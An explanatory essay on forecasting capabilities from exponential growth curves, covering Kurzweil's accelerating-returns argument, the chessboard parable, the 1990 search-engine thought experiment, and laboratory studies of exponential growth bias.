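# Judging future capabilities from exponential growth curves, and where intuition goes wrong

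## The advice and the arithmetic of exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. It therefore has a fixed doubling time, and after enough doublings it reaches sizes that few people would guess from its recent progress. Debt grows this way at compound interest, and bacteria in a fresh culture do for a while. The number of transistors that manufacturers could fit on a chip grew exponentially for several decades.

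Writers on the future of technology advise working out what steady doubling of the relevant quantity would produce by a given date before calling a capability impossible by then. This is meant to prevent the mistake of taking what a technology can do today, adding a few more improvements the size of recent ones, and dismissing the capability because the total falls absurdly short. It is about as easy to make the opposite mistake of extending the curve and treating the enormous number at the end as a prediction. It therefore matters how far a growth curve can justify moving from "this sounds absurd" to "this is plausible", and from there to "this is likely".

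### Kurzweil's two views

The best-known statement of the advice is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. People who hold what he called the "intuitive linear" view assume that progress will continue at the pace they have recently experienced. People who hold the "historical exponential" view extrapolate from the long-term record, in which, according to Kurzweil, the pace itself keeps rising. He argued that most long-range technical forecasts greatly underestimate future progress because they are based on the linear view.

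Kurzweil's favourite illustration is an exchange with a Nobel laureate on a panel, who had said that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was about right at today's rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the work would take 25 calendar years. In fact, if the rate doubles every ten years, 25 years yield about 67 years of progress at the starting rate, and a full hundred takes 30. (Kurzweil also believed that the acceleration was itself speeding up, which would shorten the wait.) His point still holds, because 30 years is much less than 100. A bigger problem is that nobody has an agreed way of counting "years of progress", so the claim that the rate of progress doubles each decade is much harder to check than a claim about chips, where engineers can count transistors.

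In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Kurzweil remarked that audiences readily agree that technical change is accelerating and then fail to apply the idea. Part of his explanation for why intelligent people take the linear view is mathematical, since a short enough piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. This is true only for very short pieces. If a quantity doubles every two years, its slope rises by only 7% in ten weeks, which nobody would notice, but the slope doubles over the full two years. Anyone who has followed a technology through several doublings has therefore seen the curve bend. To explain why these people still think linearly, Kurzweil has to add a psychological claim, that recent experience dominates memory. Laboratory studies do find that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias.

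### The chessboard

A much older story illustrates the same point. *The Chessboard Of Sissah* (2023), a blog essay, retells it from Ibn Khallikan, a thirteenth-century biographer. Sissah ibn Dahir invents chess for King Shihram and asks for a reward of one grain of wheat for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third, and so on to the sixty-fourth. The king laughs at how small the request is, until his administrators tell him he cannot meet it. The total is 2^64 − 1, or about 18 billion billion grains. At a typical weight per grain, that is about 1,400 times the world's present annual wheat harvest.

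Ibn Khallikan did not believe the total either. An accountant in Alexandria changed his mind by writing out the doublings as far as the sixteenth square, where they reach 32,768 grains. The accountant called that quantity a pint and went on doubling in pints, then bushels, then granaries, with the fortieth square filling one granary. The fiftieth square holds 1,024 granaries, which he counted as one city. The last square needed 16,384 such cities, more than there are in the world. Ibn Khallikan is a good example of someone following the advice, because he had a strong feeling that the figure was wrong and withdrew his objection when he saw the multiplication.

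Kurzweil tells the story with rice and an emperor of China, and he divides the board in half. The first 32 squares hold about 4 billion grains, which he estimates is the yield of one large field, an amount an emperor could supply. The thirty-third square alone takes one grain more than all the earlier squares together. By his count, computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings between the Second World War and 2001, so they were just entering the second half of the board, where the growth becomes startling.

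An exponential curve has no point at which growth takes off, because it grows by the same factor at every step. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, nevertheless describes a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. On the chessboard, the grain doubles on every square, and the point where growth begins to look alarming depends on how much grain the emperor owns. On a chart, it depends on the range of the vertical axis. Extending the chart by ten years and rescaling the vertical axis to fit makes the knee appear ten years later.

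### Definitions and a worked example

Let g be the growth rate per period, so that growth of 7% a year means g = 0.07. A quantity that starts at x₀ stands after t periods at

x₀ × (1 + g)^t

To find the doubling time, set (1 + g)^t equal to 2 and solve for t:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Growth of 3% a year gives a doubling time of about 23 years, 7% gives about ten years, and 41% gives two. In everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast, but a savings account at 1% grows exponentially too, and takes 70 years to double.

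On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Kurzweil's example is the number of computers connected to the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. Both rises are a quadrupling, so they are the same height on a logarithmic chart, but on an ordinary chart the first is a thousandth the height of the second. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the first rise. Kurzweil concluded that the sudden arrival of the web in the mid-1990s surprised only people looking at the ordinary chart.

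A quantity that is 1 today and doubles every two years was 0.5 two years ago, so it grew by 0.5 over that period. Linear extrapolation adds the same amount in each future period, here 0.5 every two years. The table compares this projection with continued doubling, and a third column shows slightly slower doubling.

| Years from now | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 30 months | Adding 0.5 every two years |
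|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 256 | 6 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8.5 |

Thirty years contain fifteen doublings, and 2^15 is 32,768, the number the Alexandrian accountant reached on his sixteenth square. Adding 0.5 fifteen times to the present value of 1 gives 8.5. The two projections differ by a third after two years, which a forecaster could attribute to noise, and by a factor of nearly 4,000 after thirty.

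The difference is even stranger for dates than for levels. Suppose a capability needs a level of 32,768. Under steady doubling, it is 30 years away. Someone who projects a gain of 0.5 every two years will put it about 131,000 years away and quite reasonably say "never". Much of people's confidence that things are impossible could come from making a rough calculation of this kind without noticing.

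### What small errors do to the answer

The third column of the table assumes a doubling time of 30 months instead of 24. Two analysts fitting a line to noisy data could easily differ by that much. Over thirty years, the slower rate gives twelve doublings, or 4,096-fold growth, an eighth of the 32,768-fold growth at the faster rate. The gap widens over time, reaching a factor of 64 after 60 years. A logarithmic chart tends to make this gap look small, because an eightfold shortfall takes up only a fifth of the height of a chart that runs from 1 to 32,768.

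An error about the level needed has a different effect. Suppose the forecaster expected the capability at a level of 32,768, but it requires ten times that. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 is close to 10), so with a two-year doubling time the capability arrives 6.6 years later than forecast. If the requirement is a hundred times higher, it arrives about 13 years later. On the linear projection, a tenfold higher requirement would mean waiting ten times as long.

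Kurzweil relied on this second property in predicting when machines would match the brain. He estimated the brain's capacity at 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations a second per connection, or 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing around 2023. Any of the three factors could be badly off, but he argued that errors of even several orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years. He estimated that an error by a factor of 100 would shift it by about six years, because computing power per dollar was by his measure doubling roughly every year.

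He is right about the arithmetic, and the argument is one of the better reasons for taking growth curves seriously. A forecaster can know very little about the requirement and still get the decade right, but only if the doubling continues at the assumed pace. If the doubling time is ten years, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 33 years. If growth stops just short of the true requirement, the predicted capability never arrives. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how long the growth will last rather than exactly how much is needed.

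### From the curve to the capability

To predict from exponential growth that people will be able to do something new, a forecaster has to claim that a quantity has grown exponentially, that it will keep growing for long enough, and that reaching a certain level will bring the capability. Any of these claims can be false even if the other two are true.

The historical record contains more than one trend that could be extended. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Thirty years at the first rate give a thousandfold increase, and at the last a billionfold. A writer must also choose which technologies to plot. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, a post on the discussion site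 LessWrong, includes the complaint that he picked his examples and left out the many technologies that did not follow his law. Someone replied there that the complaint is of little use without specific cases. That is fair, but the concern is sound, because if a writer looks through many technologies and shows only those that grew exponentially, the charts will look like a law whether or not there is one.

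The second step is about the future, so past data alone cannot settle it. Kurzweil himself held that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and flattens out, so his argument relied on engineers finding a successor each time.

Forecasters probably discuss the third step least, and its difficulty varies greatly from case to case. For the project to read the human genome, it was almost trivial. When the project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the day, but Kurzweil notes that it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The growing quantity was the speed of reading DNA and the capability was having read a given amount of it, so enough growth in speed was all the capability required. (Had the speed doubled every year, less than 1% of the work would have been done with seven years to go, and the critics' estimate would still have seemed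 reasonable.) The step was slightly harder in chess. Kurzweil recalls that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, was scornful of computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Kurzweil credits the yearly doubling of computer power, which multiplied it by 32 over five years. That explanation depends on faster machines playing better chess, which they did with the programs of the time.

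A forecast of human-level intelligence depends mostly on the third step. Kurzweil acknowledges that computing capacity is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and that the organisation and content of the software matter too. He proposes to get the software by scanning and copying the brain, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries, and he expects such robots to be viable by 2030. This is a separate forecast about other technologies, with its own three steps, and it does not follow from the curve for computing power. Computing power could have grown exactly as he projected without producing human-level intelligence.

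A forecaster needs all three steps to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the whole inference has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 chance, or about 51%. That is the chance of reaching the capability along this particular curve. The capability could also arrive by another route, so a failed step doesn't prove that it won't.

### Possible, plausible and probable

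People who argue about such forecasts often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. A capability is possible if nothing in logic or physics rules it out. It is plausible if someone can also describe a path to it that fits what is known and has no step we have good reason to reject. It is probable if, after weighing every step, a forecaster judges it more likely than not to arrive by the date in question. Many possible things have no known path to them. Several plausible futures can also exclude each other, in which case at most one of them can be probable.

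The advice to work out the doublings applies mainly to the middle word. It can't show that something is possible, because one can keep multiplying by two on paper indefinitely. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. An eighth doubling would cover two lakes, so judging what is possible also requires knowing what limits the growth, such as the size of the lake.

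If there is no known obstacle, however, the calculation removes one common reason for disbelief, that the capability is too far beyond what exists today. If a well-documented trend would close the gap within thirty years, the size of the gap is no longer an argument against the idea, and anyone who still dismisses it has to name the step that fails. That is enough to move a claim from absurd to plausible, provided that the second and third steps also have some support.

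It does not make the claim probable. That requires evidence on how long such trends usually last and how closely the capability follows the quantity, which multiplication cannot provide. Kurzweil has gone much further. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his law of accelerating returns as a trend that he offers as proof that the Singularity, his name for a future rupture caused by extremely rapid technological change, is "not just likely but inevitable". A forecaster can get from a growth curve to that conclusion only by treating the second and third steps as certain.

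## The thought experiment of showing a modern search engine to someone from 1990

People who warn against calling things impossible often tell a story instead of doing the arithmetic. They ask the listener to imagine showing a modern search engine to someone from 1990. The time traveller types a few words into a pocket-sized device and almost at once gets a free list of pages on exactly that subject. *The Future of Search* (MacKenzie, 2025) estimates that the web has more than a billion sites and over fifty times as many pages, so the engine has picked those few from at least 50 billion. The person from 1990 would have found this incredible, yet it exists. The moral is that finding a forecast for 2060 incredible is only weak evidence against it.

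The story has many versions. In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, the writer Tim Urban imagined bringing George Washington to the present and concluded that the shock would kill him. In *We Are the Web*, the magazine editor Kevin Kelly (2005) made almost the same argument as the search-engine story, but started from 1995. He listed what anyone could get online by 2005, including satellite images, live traffic reports and a growing encyclopedia, all with an index that worked. He spent several weeks reading old magazines and newspapers and reported that nobody had forecast that all this would be available on demand and free of charge. He thought that anyone who had forecast it in 1995 would have been told that all the investment firms in the world didn't have enough money to pay for it.

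Someone from 1990 could be amazed by a modern search engine even if they had never thought it impossible and had looked forward to such a machine for years. The argument works only if that person would have rejected a forecast of the search engine. Whether people in 1990 would have done so can be checked against what they wrote and said at the time.

### The smartphone version and the dispute over it

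Marius Hobbhahn (2022) uses a smartphone version of this thought experiment in *The next decades might be wild*, a LessWrong post that imagines the development of AI up to mid-century. Expecting some readers to find his story crazy, he wrote that someone in 1990 or 2000 would have thought it wild that smartphones and computers would outnumber people by 2020. He suggested that human-level AIs might similarly outnumber people in 2050. If this sounds ridiculous, he wrote, it might just be because we are bad at predicting exponential growth and disruptive technology.

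One reader wanted people to copy the paragraph onto a card and memorise it. Another, who writes as titotal, said it was wrong and advised against repeating it. Titotal counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as 15 years old in 1990, though it was 25 years old counting from Gordon Moore's first paper on the subject, in 1965. Personal computers had already reached about 20% of the British market by 1990 and would reach 40% by 2000. Titotal argued that anyone in 1990 who had heard of Moore's law would not have been very surprised to find small computers everywhere thirty years later, though someone in 1980 might have been.

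The arithmetic supports titotal's argument. A share that doubles from 20% in 1990 to 40% in 2000, and keeps doubling every decade, passes 100% in about 2013. That makes sense only if people own several machines each, as many now do. Prices support the argument too. If the cost of computing halves every two years, computing that cost $3,000 in 1990 costs about nine cents in 2020.

A third commenter replied that this showed what people should have concluded, not what they did conclude. The commenter acknowledged that some individuals had predicted small devices everywhere, but asked for evidence of what the average pundit or technology company employee had thought. Hobbhahn wanted to know too. He added a note to the post saying that the right period was probably 1980 to 2020 for computers, which is forty years instead of thirty, and 1993 to 2020 for mobile phones. The longer period for computers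 weakens his comparison somewhat, since he was writing in 2022 about 2050, only 28 years ahead.

Nobody in the thread produced the evidence, but at least one pundit is on record. In a 1985 New York Times column quoted in TechRadar's *Ridiculous tech predictions from 1990s business magazines that actually came true*, Erik Sandberg-Diment wrote that he could not imagine the average user taking a computer along when fishing, "no matter how inexpensive the machines become". He had already allowed for any fall in price, so working out the doublings would not have changed his mind. He was wrong about what people would want to do with a cheap computer. Technology writer M.G. Siegler similarly guesses that people in 1987 could probably picture mobile phones getting smaller and cheaper but had no frame of reference for a sheet of glass with all human knowledge on it.

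### What people in 1990 expected of search

In 1990, the idea of searching a vast library from a desk was already 45 years old. The American engineer Vannevar Bush described the memex in 1945 as a desk that would store a person's books and papers on microfilm and let the reader jump between linked items. Gordon Bell, who had designed computers since the 1960s, said in a talk printed in Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine* (1999) that many people regard the memex as the original vision of the web, though none of the technology turned out as Bush had expected.

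The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov came even closer in 1988. In an interview that The Marginalian (2011) reprinted, he looked forward to computer outlets in every home, connected to enormous libraries, where anyone could ask any question and get an answer. He assumed this would happen and was more interested in what it would do for children bored at school.

Some people were already searching by computer in 1990. American lawyers had been able to search the full text of court decisions on Lexis since 1973, and librarians used Dialog to search scientific abstracts, though both services were expensive. In 1990 Alan Emtage, a student at McGill University in Montreal, wrote Archie, a program that collected lists of the files in public internet archives and let users look them up by name. A lawyer or librarian from 1990 would have found most of a modern search engine familiar, except for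 the size of its collection and the fact that it is free.

Bill Gates made search part of his keynote speech at the Comdex trade show on 12 November 1990. Microsoft handed out a white paper, *Information at Your Fingertips* (1990), which describes a computer that finds a file from a keyword, a phrase, the topic or the author. The operating system would index everything automatically, including files elsewhere on the network. The computer would connect to "all the information out there", in effect giving the user the world's largest hard disk, and the user would not need to know where any of the information was. David Bau, who worked at Microsoft in the 1990s, writes in *Information At Your Fingertips* (2007) that Gates also demonstrated a tool that found any file on a network by its contents.

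A computer industry audience saw a version of this thought experiment in 1990, in a speech by Microsoft. The company mainly had in mind office documents that users would need authorisation to see, and it did not describe a public collection that strangers would fill with pages for free. Still, nobody who heard the speech would have called keyword search across a worldwide network absurd.

Outside the industry there was much more disbelief. Kelly recalls presenting the internet to the leaders of the American television network ABC in 1989. One of them, Stephen Weiswasser, told him it would be "the CB radio of the '90s", after a craze for two-way radio that had faded. In late 1994 Time magazine explained why the internet would never go mainstream, and a few months later the astronomer Cliff Stoll dismissed online shopping in Newsweek as baloney. (He later opened a small online shop.)

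It is harder to find out what ordinary people thought. Elon University's *Early 1990s Database* holds more than 4,000 statements about the internet from 1990 to 1995, but they come from about 1,000 people whom the university describes as stakeholders. Most of them had some reason to think about the internet, which hardly anyone had in 1990. In a 1993 interview also kept by Elon University, Gates expected information at people's fingertips to have largely arrived within four or five years. He was about right, but his view can't be taken as typical.

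### Which part would have been surprising

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, writes in *What has surprised me in computer technology* (2022) that nothing had ever astonished him professionally as much as Infoseek, an early web search engine that his colleague David McAllester showed him in 1995. He was amazed that it was even feasible, and says he still is after teaching a graduate course on search engines seven times.

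Davis's recollection is the best evidence for the story's premise in the period's memoirs, because he knew the field and was looking at a much cruder engine than today's. But he was recalling it 27 years later, and people tend to misremember what they used to believe once they know how things turned out. Davis admits that friends have accused him of this. Hindsight would usually make him remember having expected search, though, and he remembers that he didn't.

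In their own thought experiment, the friends claimed that anyone in 1980 or 1990 who heard what GPT-3 and other AI systems of 2022 could do would have concluded that machines were close to human intelligence. Davis thinks his earlier self would have been impressed, but that a fair demonstration would have included the strange failures too and left him thinking there was a long way to go. Similarly, a time traveller who wants to impress people with a modern search engine will choose queries that work and leave out the advertisements. Davis complains that Google's count of results for an exact phrase is often too high by orders of magnitude, and that most organisations' own search engines are so bad that it is better to search their sites with Google.

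The relevance of the answer would probably have impressed people in 1990 more than its speed. That year the critic Neil Postman complained, in a passage included in Elon University's *The Top 20 Edgy/Incisive Quotes of 1990-1995*, that people were drowning in information and had no way to filter it. Someone who agreed with him could easily have believed that a machine could hold every document in the world and still expected it to be useless.

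Kelly was most surprised that ordinary people wrote most of the web's content. He had believed in a world of linked documents since 1984, when he met Ted Nelson, who had been promoting the idea since the 1960s. But as an editor of *Wired* in the early 1990s, he published visions of better television, with 5,000 channels of professionally made content. Nelson had not expected ordinary people to write most of the content either, and planned for customers to read his linked documents in franchised shops. Kelly (2008), in *The World Question Center 2008*, says he had also been sure that an encyclopedia anyone could edit was impossible, because bored young people would vandalise it and well-meaning contributors would misremember facts. Davis lists the web's unpaid authors and Wikipedia among his own surprises.

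### What growth supplied and what it did not

Much of a modern search engine depends on exponential growth. If the cost of storing and processing data halves every two years, equipment that would have cost a billion dollars in 1990 costs about $3,800 in 2026. Google already relied on these falling costs when it started in 1998. MacKenzie describes how its engineers, who could not afford powerful computers, lined metal trays with cork and filled them with the parts of cheap PCs. By June 2000 these machines had processed more than a billion web pages. At the same rate of halving, every $10 million of hardware in 2000 would have cost $320 million ten years earlier, and no start-up would have tried to build such a system at that price.

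The table sets out what else each feature needed.

| Feature of modern search | Nearest equivalent in 1990 | What growth supplied | What else it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Keyword search in paid databases | Faster processors and connections | Software that splits one job among thousands of machines |
| Coverage | Archie's lists of file names | Cheap storage | The web, and millions of people publishing on it |
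| Relevance | A good librarian | Enough computing power to analyse every link | Ranking pages by the links to them |
| No charge | The public library | A lower cost per search | Advertising next to the results |
| Availability anywhere | Bulky mobile phones | Smaller and cheaper chips | Phones that people wanted to use for reading |

The relevance of search results shows most clearly why growth was not enough. Early search engines matched the words in a query against the words on each page. Owners of pornographic sites filled their pages with popular but unrelated words, often in the same colour as the background to hide them from readers. By the late 1990s, MacKenzie writes, an innocent search for "skiing" or "best colleges" could easily bring up a list of porn sites. Faster computers would have produced the same list sooner, and the growth of the web was making the problem worse because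 each new page was one more for the engine to sort through.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, solved the problem of ranking search results by treating a link like a citation in a scientific paper. In their method, PageRank, a page scores highly if many pages link to it, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. Because every score depends on other scores, one way to calculate them is to give all pages the same score at the start, work out new scores from the links, and repeat until the scores settle. The links to a page are on other people's sites, so Google had to collect nearly the whole web before it could rank any of it well. PageRank therefore needed cheap hardware to be useful, but it also needed an idea that the hardware had not produced.

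A search engine also needed revenue, which falling costs did not provide. Kelly recalls that internet rules prohibited commercial use until 1991. In 1994 a British Telecom manager told a conference of software publishers that he was "not sure how you'd make money out of it". Thirty years later, Google earned nearly $200 billion in a year from advertisements beside its search results.

The sceptics Kelly describes had calculated that 5,000 channels of professional content would cost 5,000 times as much as one, which was more than any company or industry could afford. Their multiplication was correct, but they assumed that somebody would have to pay the authors, who turned out to be willing to work for nothing. They had not underestimated exponential growth, so a better feel for doubling would not have helped them.

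Bell, like Kurzweil, thought that most people missed the internet's exponential growth while the numbers were small. By his account, its use had doubled every year all along, so someone with the right chart in 1990 could have forecast the number of users several years ahead. The chart would not have shown the web, which Bell says nobody anticipated and which appeared just in time to keep the growth going. He also calculated that, if the doubling continued, internet users would outnumber human beings in about 2003, which he knew was impossible. In 2005, Kelly put the number of people online at a billion, a sixth of the world's population.

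Growth was the main issue in one of Davis's examples. In about 1984 he told his wife that they would not live to see anything like YouTube or Netflix, because he greatly underestimated how much data a connection could carry. A home modem then carried about 1,200 bits a second, and compressed video of roughly videotape quality needs about a thousand times as much, or ten doublings. If capacity doubled every two years, it would reach that level in 2004, a year before YouTube opened. But Bell, speaking in the late 1990s, put the growth of telephone capacity at only about 15% a year, which means doubling every five years and reaching that level in 2034. Working out the doublings would have corrected Davis only if he had also picked the right trend.

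Microsoft had the growth and the vision but did not build the search engine, and Bau blames the company's culture. In 1991 it hired leading language researchers from IBM, hoping to sift huge libraries of data for key information. But prestige at Microsoft came from writing software such as Windows and Office, not from collecting and cataloguing information. The researchers' work went into Word, where they built what Bau calls the world's best grammar checker. Somebody else built the search engine, so a forecaster in 1990 could have been right to expect the capability but wrong to bet on the most obvious company.

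### An example chosen because it came true

People tell this story about search engines because they exist, and nobody tells it about a technology that never appeared. If the storyteller can pick any success from the past 35 years, the story will always end in success, whether such successes are common or very rare.

Bell is candid about forecasts that proved too optimistic, including his own. In 1960 he had no doubt that computers would recognise speech by 1980. Two years later the head of RCA's laboratories described a machine that would type what it heard, a second that would translate it and a third that would read the translation aloud. In 1981 a senior AT&T manager expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to be everywhere by 1985, but it never was. Bell planned a computer with a thousand processors for 1989, but it only became available in 1996. That year he also bet a friend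 that videophones would be widely used by 2001, and he soon expected to lose.

Several of these things did eventually arrive. An ordinary phone now does everything RCA's three machines were meant to do. Bell himself says he is usually too optimistic by a factor of two, so a problem he expects to take 20 years takes 40. But the thought experiment is about what will exist by a given date, so a forecast that comes true 20 years late still fails. Other hopes remain unmet. Davis remembers researchers in the 1970s and 1980s expecting computers to help solve the philosophical problem of induction (what justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones) and to provide a complete account of how language works. He thinks comparatively little of this has happened.

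A similar story can be told about slow progress. If a time traveller had visited Bell in 1960 and shown him an office from 1980, with typists still typing every letter by hand, Bell would have found that incredible too. By the logic of the search-engine story, we should therefore also distrust our disbelief when someone says that a technology will hardly progress in the next twenty years.

To know how much weight disbelief deserves, we would need to compare how often successful and failed forecasts had sounded incredible. Suppose 80% of the failures had, and 40% of the successes. Sounding incredible should then halve the odds that a forecast comes true, so that an even chance becomes one in three. Disbelief would be weak evidence against the forecast, as the story claims. If only 4% of the successes had sounded incredible, the odds would fall by a factor of 20, and an even chance would become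 about 5%. The example of a modern search engine is compatible with either figure, because it shows only that some successes sounded incredible.

The comparison is hard to make because the records are lopsided. People like to collect quotes from experts who wrongly said something would never happen. They rarely record the wild ideas that everybody rejected and that came to nothing, so nobody knows how many of those there were.

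The thought experiment does refute the rule that whatever a well-informed person finds incredible will not exist a generation later, and Davis's reaction to Infoseek is enough to show this. Anyone who rejects a forecast only because it sounds strange, which writers on LessWrong call the absurdity heuristic, therefore needs a better reason. But the experiment doesn't help anyone tell the next search engine from the next videophone, and it is poor evidence for trusting growth curves. In 1990 Microsoft could describe a believable path to keyword search across a network, and computing was getting cheaper fast enough to support it, so that part was already plausible. If Kelly is right about the old magazines, nobody had described a path to a free index of pages written by millions of unpaid strangers, yet that arrived too.

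## Laboratory experiments on how people judge exponential growth

For about fifty years, psychologists have been testing whether people judge growth in the linear way that Kurzweil described. They usually show people the first few values of a series that grows exponentially and ask what its value will be some years later. Most people answer far too low, which is the evidence for exponential growth bias. However, the size of the error varies enormously with how researchers ask the question, and critics have disputed whether the most famous experiment shows an error at all.

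### The pollution index

The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published what seems to be the first such experiment in 1975, in *Misperception of exponential growth*. They showed people a pollution index for each year from 1970 to 1974, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate for 1979. The values are successive powers of e, rounded to whole numbers, so the index grows by a factor of about 2.718 each year. Wagenaar and Sagaria took the correct answer for 1979 to be e^10, or about 22,026. Ninety per cent of their subjects gave an answer less than half as large.

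Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a formula. If the true series is

y = e^(bx)

where x is the number of years and b sets the rate of growth (b is 1 for the pollution index), then people extrapolate as if it were

y = (α × e^(βb))^x

Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a general multiplier unrelated to the rate of growth. Someone with both at 1 extrapolates perfectly. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar reported that β was about 0.20 for most people who saw the series as numbers and about 0.04 for most who saw it as a graph.

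With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a person multiplies by e^0.2, or 1.22, each year instead of by 2.72. Five such steps take the index from 148 to 403, which is 55 times too low. With β at 0.04, the estimate is 181. People differed mainly in α. Someone with the same β of 0.20 but an α of 1.5 would have answered about 3,060. The people who did best in the experiment were therefore more willing to write down a large number, but not much more sensitive to the rate of growth than anyone else.

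Wagenaar and Sagaria also had people extrapolate one year at a time and found that they multiplied by the same factor at every step. Wagenaar took this as the most direct evidence that people are right to multiply by a constant factor but use the wrong one.

### Whether the subjects were wrong

By January 2022, other researchers had cited this experiment at least 320 times, and citations had become much more frequent since the Covid-19 pandemic began. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judged the experiment seriously flawed and complained that researchers had repeated its errors for decades instead of reading it critically. He also thought the case showed how easily even experienced, well-meaning researchers underestimate exponential growth.

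The British psychologist Gregory Jones raised a basic objection to these experiments in 1979. Jones (1984) restated it in *Perception of inflation*, arguing that Wagenaar and his colleagues never told their subjects what rule had produced the numbers. Without a rule, no continuation of a series, including 22,026, is more correct than any other. The table gives several ways to continue the pollution index.

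| Rule for continuing 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Value for 1979 |
|---|---|
| Multiply by e each year | 22,026 |
| Multiply by 7/3, the ratio of the first two values | 10,236 |
| Follow the fourth-degree polynomial through all five values | 4,353 |
| Follow the best-fitting quadratic curve | 955 |
| Add 93, the most recent increase, each year | 613 |
| Use Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula with β = 0.20 and α = 1 | 403 |

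The polynomial (a formula that adds up multiples of x, x², x³ and x⁴) passes exactly through the five whole numbers that the subjects saw, while the exponential curve does not, because the numbers were rounded. Hardly anyone would think of the polynomial intuitively. The second row is a bigger problem for Wagenaar and Sagaria. A subject who recognised the exponential growth, took the factor from the first two values and multiplied without error would have answered 10,236, which would have put them among the 90% who answered less than half the correct value. The factor was only 14% too low, but the error compounded over five multiplications.

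People may also have used what they knew about pollution. The index rises almost 150-fold in five years, from 148 to 22,026, and someone who expected a government to step in before it got that high had a good reason to answer low. In later experiments, Wagenaar and his colleagues added a condition, such as "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend" or "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". This rules out interference but doesn't tell the subjects which curve to continue.

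Jones's objection is a good argument against the claim that the subjects made a mistake. It is a weaker argument against using the experiment to explain how people dismiss forecasts, because the subjects behaved the same way whatever the right answer was. They saw a series in which each increase was two or three times the one before, and many continued it at roughly the pace of its last increase. Someone who does that with a technology that is growing exponentially will make a projection that is much too low, even if nobody told them what rule the technology follows.

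### Experiments that state the growth rate

The psychologist Gideon Keren avoided the problem in experiments published in 1983. In one condition, he told Canadian subjects that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that the rate of inflation over this period was 70%. He then asked for the price 13 years later at the same rate. This question has a correct answer, 3 × 1.7^13, or $2,971, but the median estimate was $20.70.

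That is less than a hundredth of the right answer, and very close to what a straight line would give. The price had risen by $1.24 in the last year, and 13 more increases of that size would bring it to $19.12. Even adding 70% of the original $3 every year, as simple interest does, would bring it to $30.30. Since Keren's subjects knew both the rule and the rate, their answer was a real error, as large as the one Wagenaar and Sagaria had reported.

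Keren repeated the experiment in Israel, where people had recently lived through high inflation. The Israelis gave higher estimates than the Canadians, but their estimates were still far too low. Experience with rapid growth therefore seems to help somewhat, though the two groups could also differ in many other ways.

Jones and Keren agreed about these results but disagreed about how the subjects reached their answers. Keren used Wagenaar's formula, in which people apply the right rule with the wrong values. The formula produces the median answer only with a starting price of $5.73 instead of $3 and a period of 2.43 years instead of 13. Jones found this implausible because the subjects had the correct price and number of years in front of them. He thought they saw that the series was speeding up and continued it along a quadratic, the simplest curve that speeds up. The best-fitting quadratic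 gives $55.40 for the last price, which is more than twice as high as it should be but much closer than $2,971.

Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that the existing data could not decide between the two accounts and that Jones had no experimental support for the details of his. Both points seem fair. Which account is right matters little for forecasting, because on either one people's estimates fall short by a larger factor the further ahead they look.

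### Falling series and longer records

People judge exponential change much better when the quantity is falling. Timmers and Wagenaar got the idea from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 better than the same product written from 1 up to 8, because starting with the large numbers made them think of large answers.

To see how this might help with growth, we can reverse the pollution index so that it falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. Five years later it reaches 3. This fall is easier to believe than a rise from 148 to 22,026, although the index changes by the same factor in both.

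Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht a booklet of 21 falling series covering 1971 to 1975, allowed 30 seconds for each, and told them to use intuition instead of formal mathematics. Some of the students had to predict the value for 1980. The best quarter of this group matched exponential extrapolation, and the median student's β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the numbers, compared with about 0.20 for the rising series. The worst quarter did hardly any better than with the rising series.

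The fitted formula illustrates the improvement. For a series that starts at 1,000 and halves roughly every year (b = −0.7), the median student's estimate for 1980 would be about 6, or about three times the correct value of just under 2. For a series that rises at the same rate, a person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would be wrong by a factor of 16.

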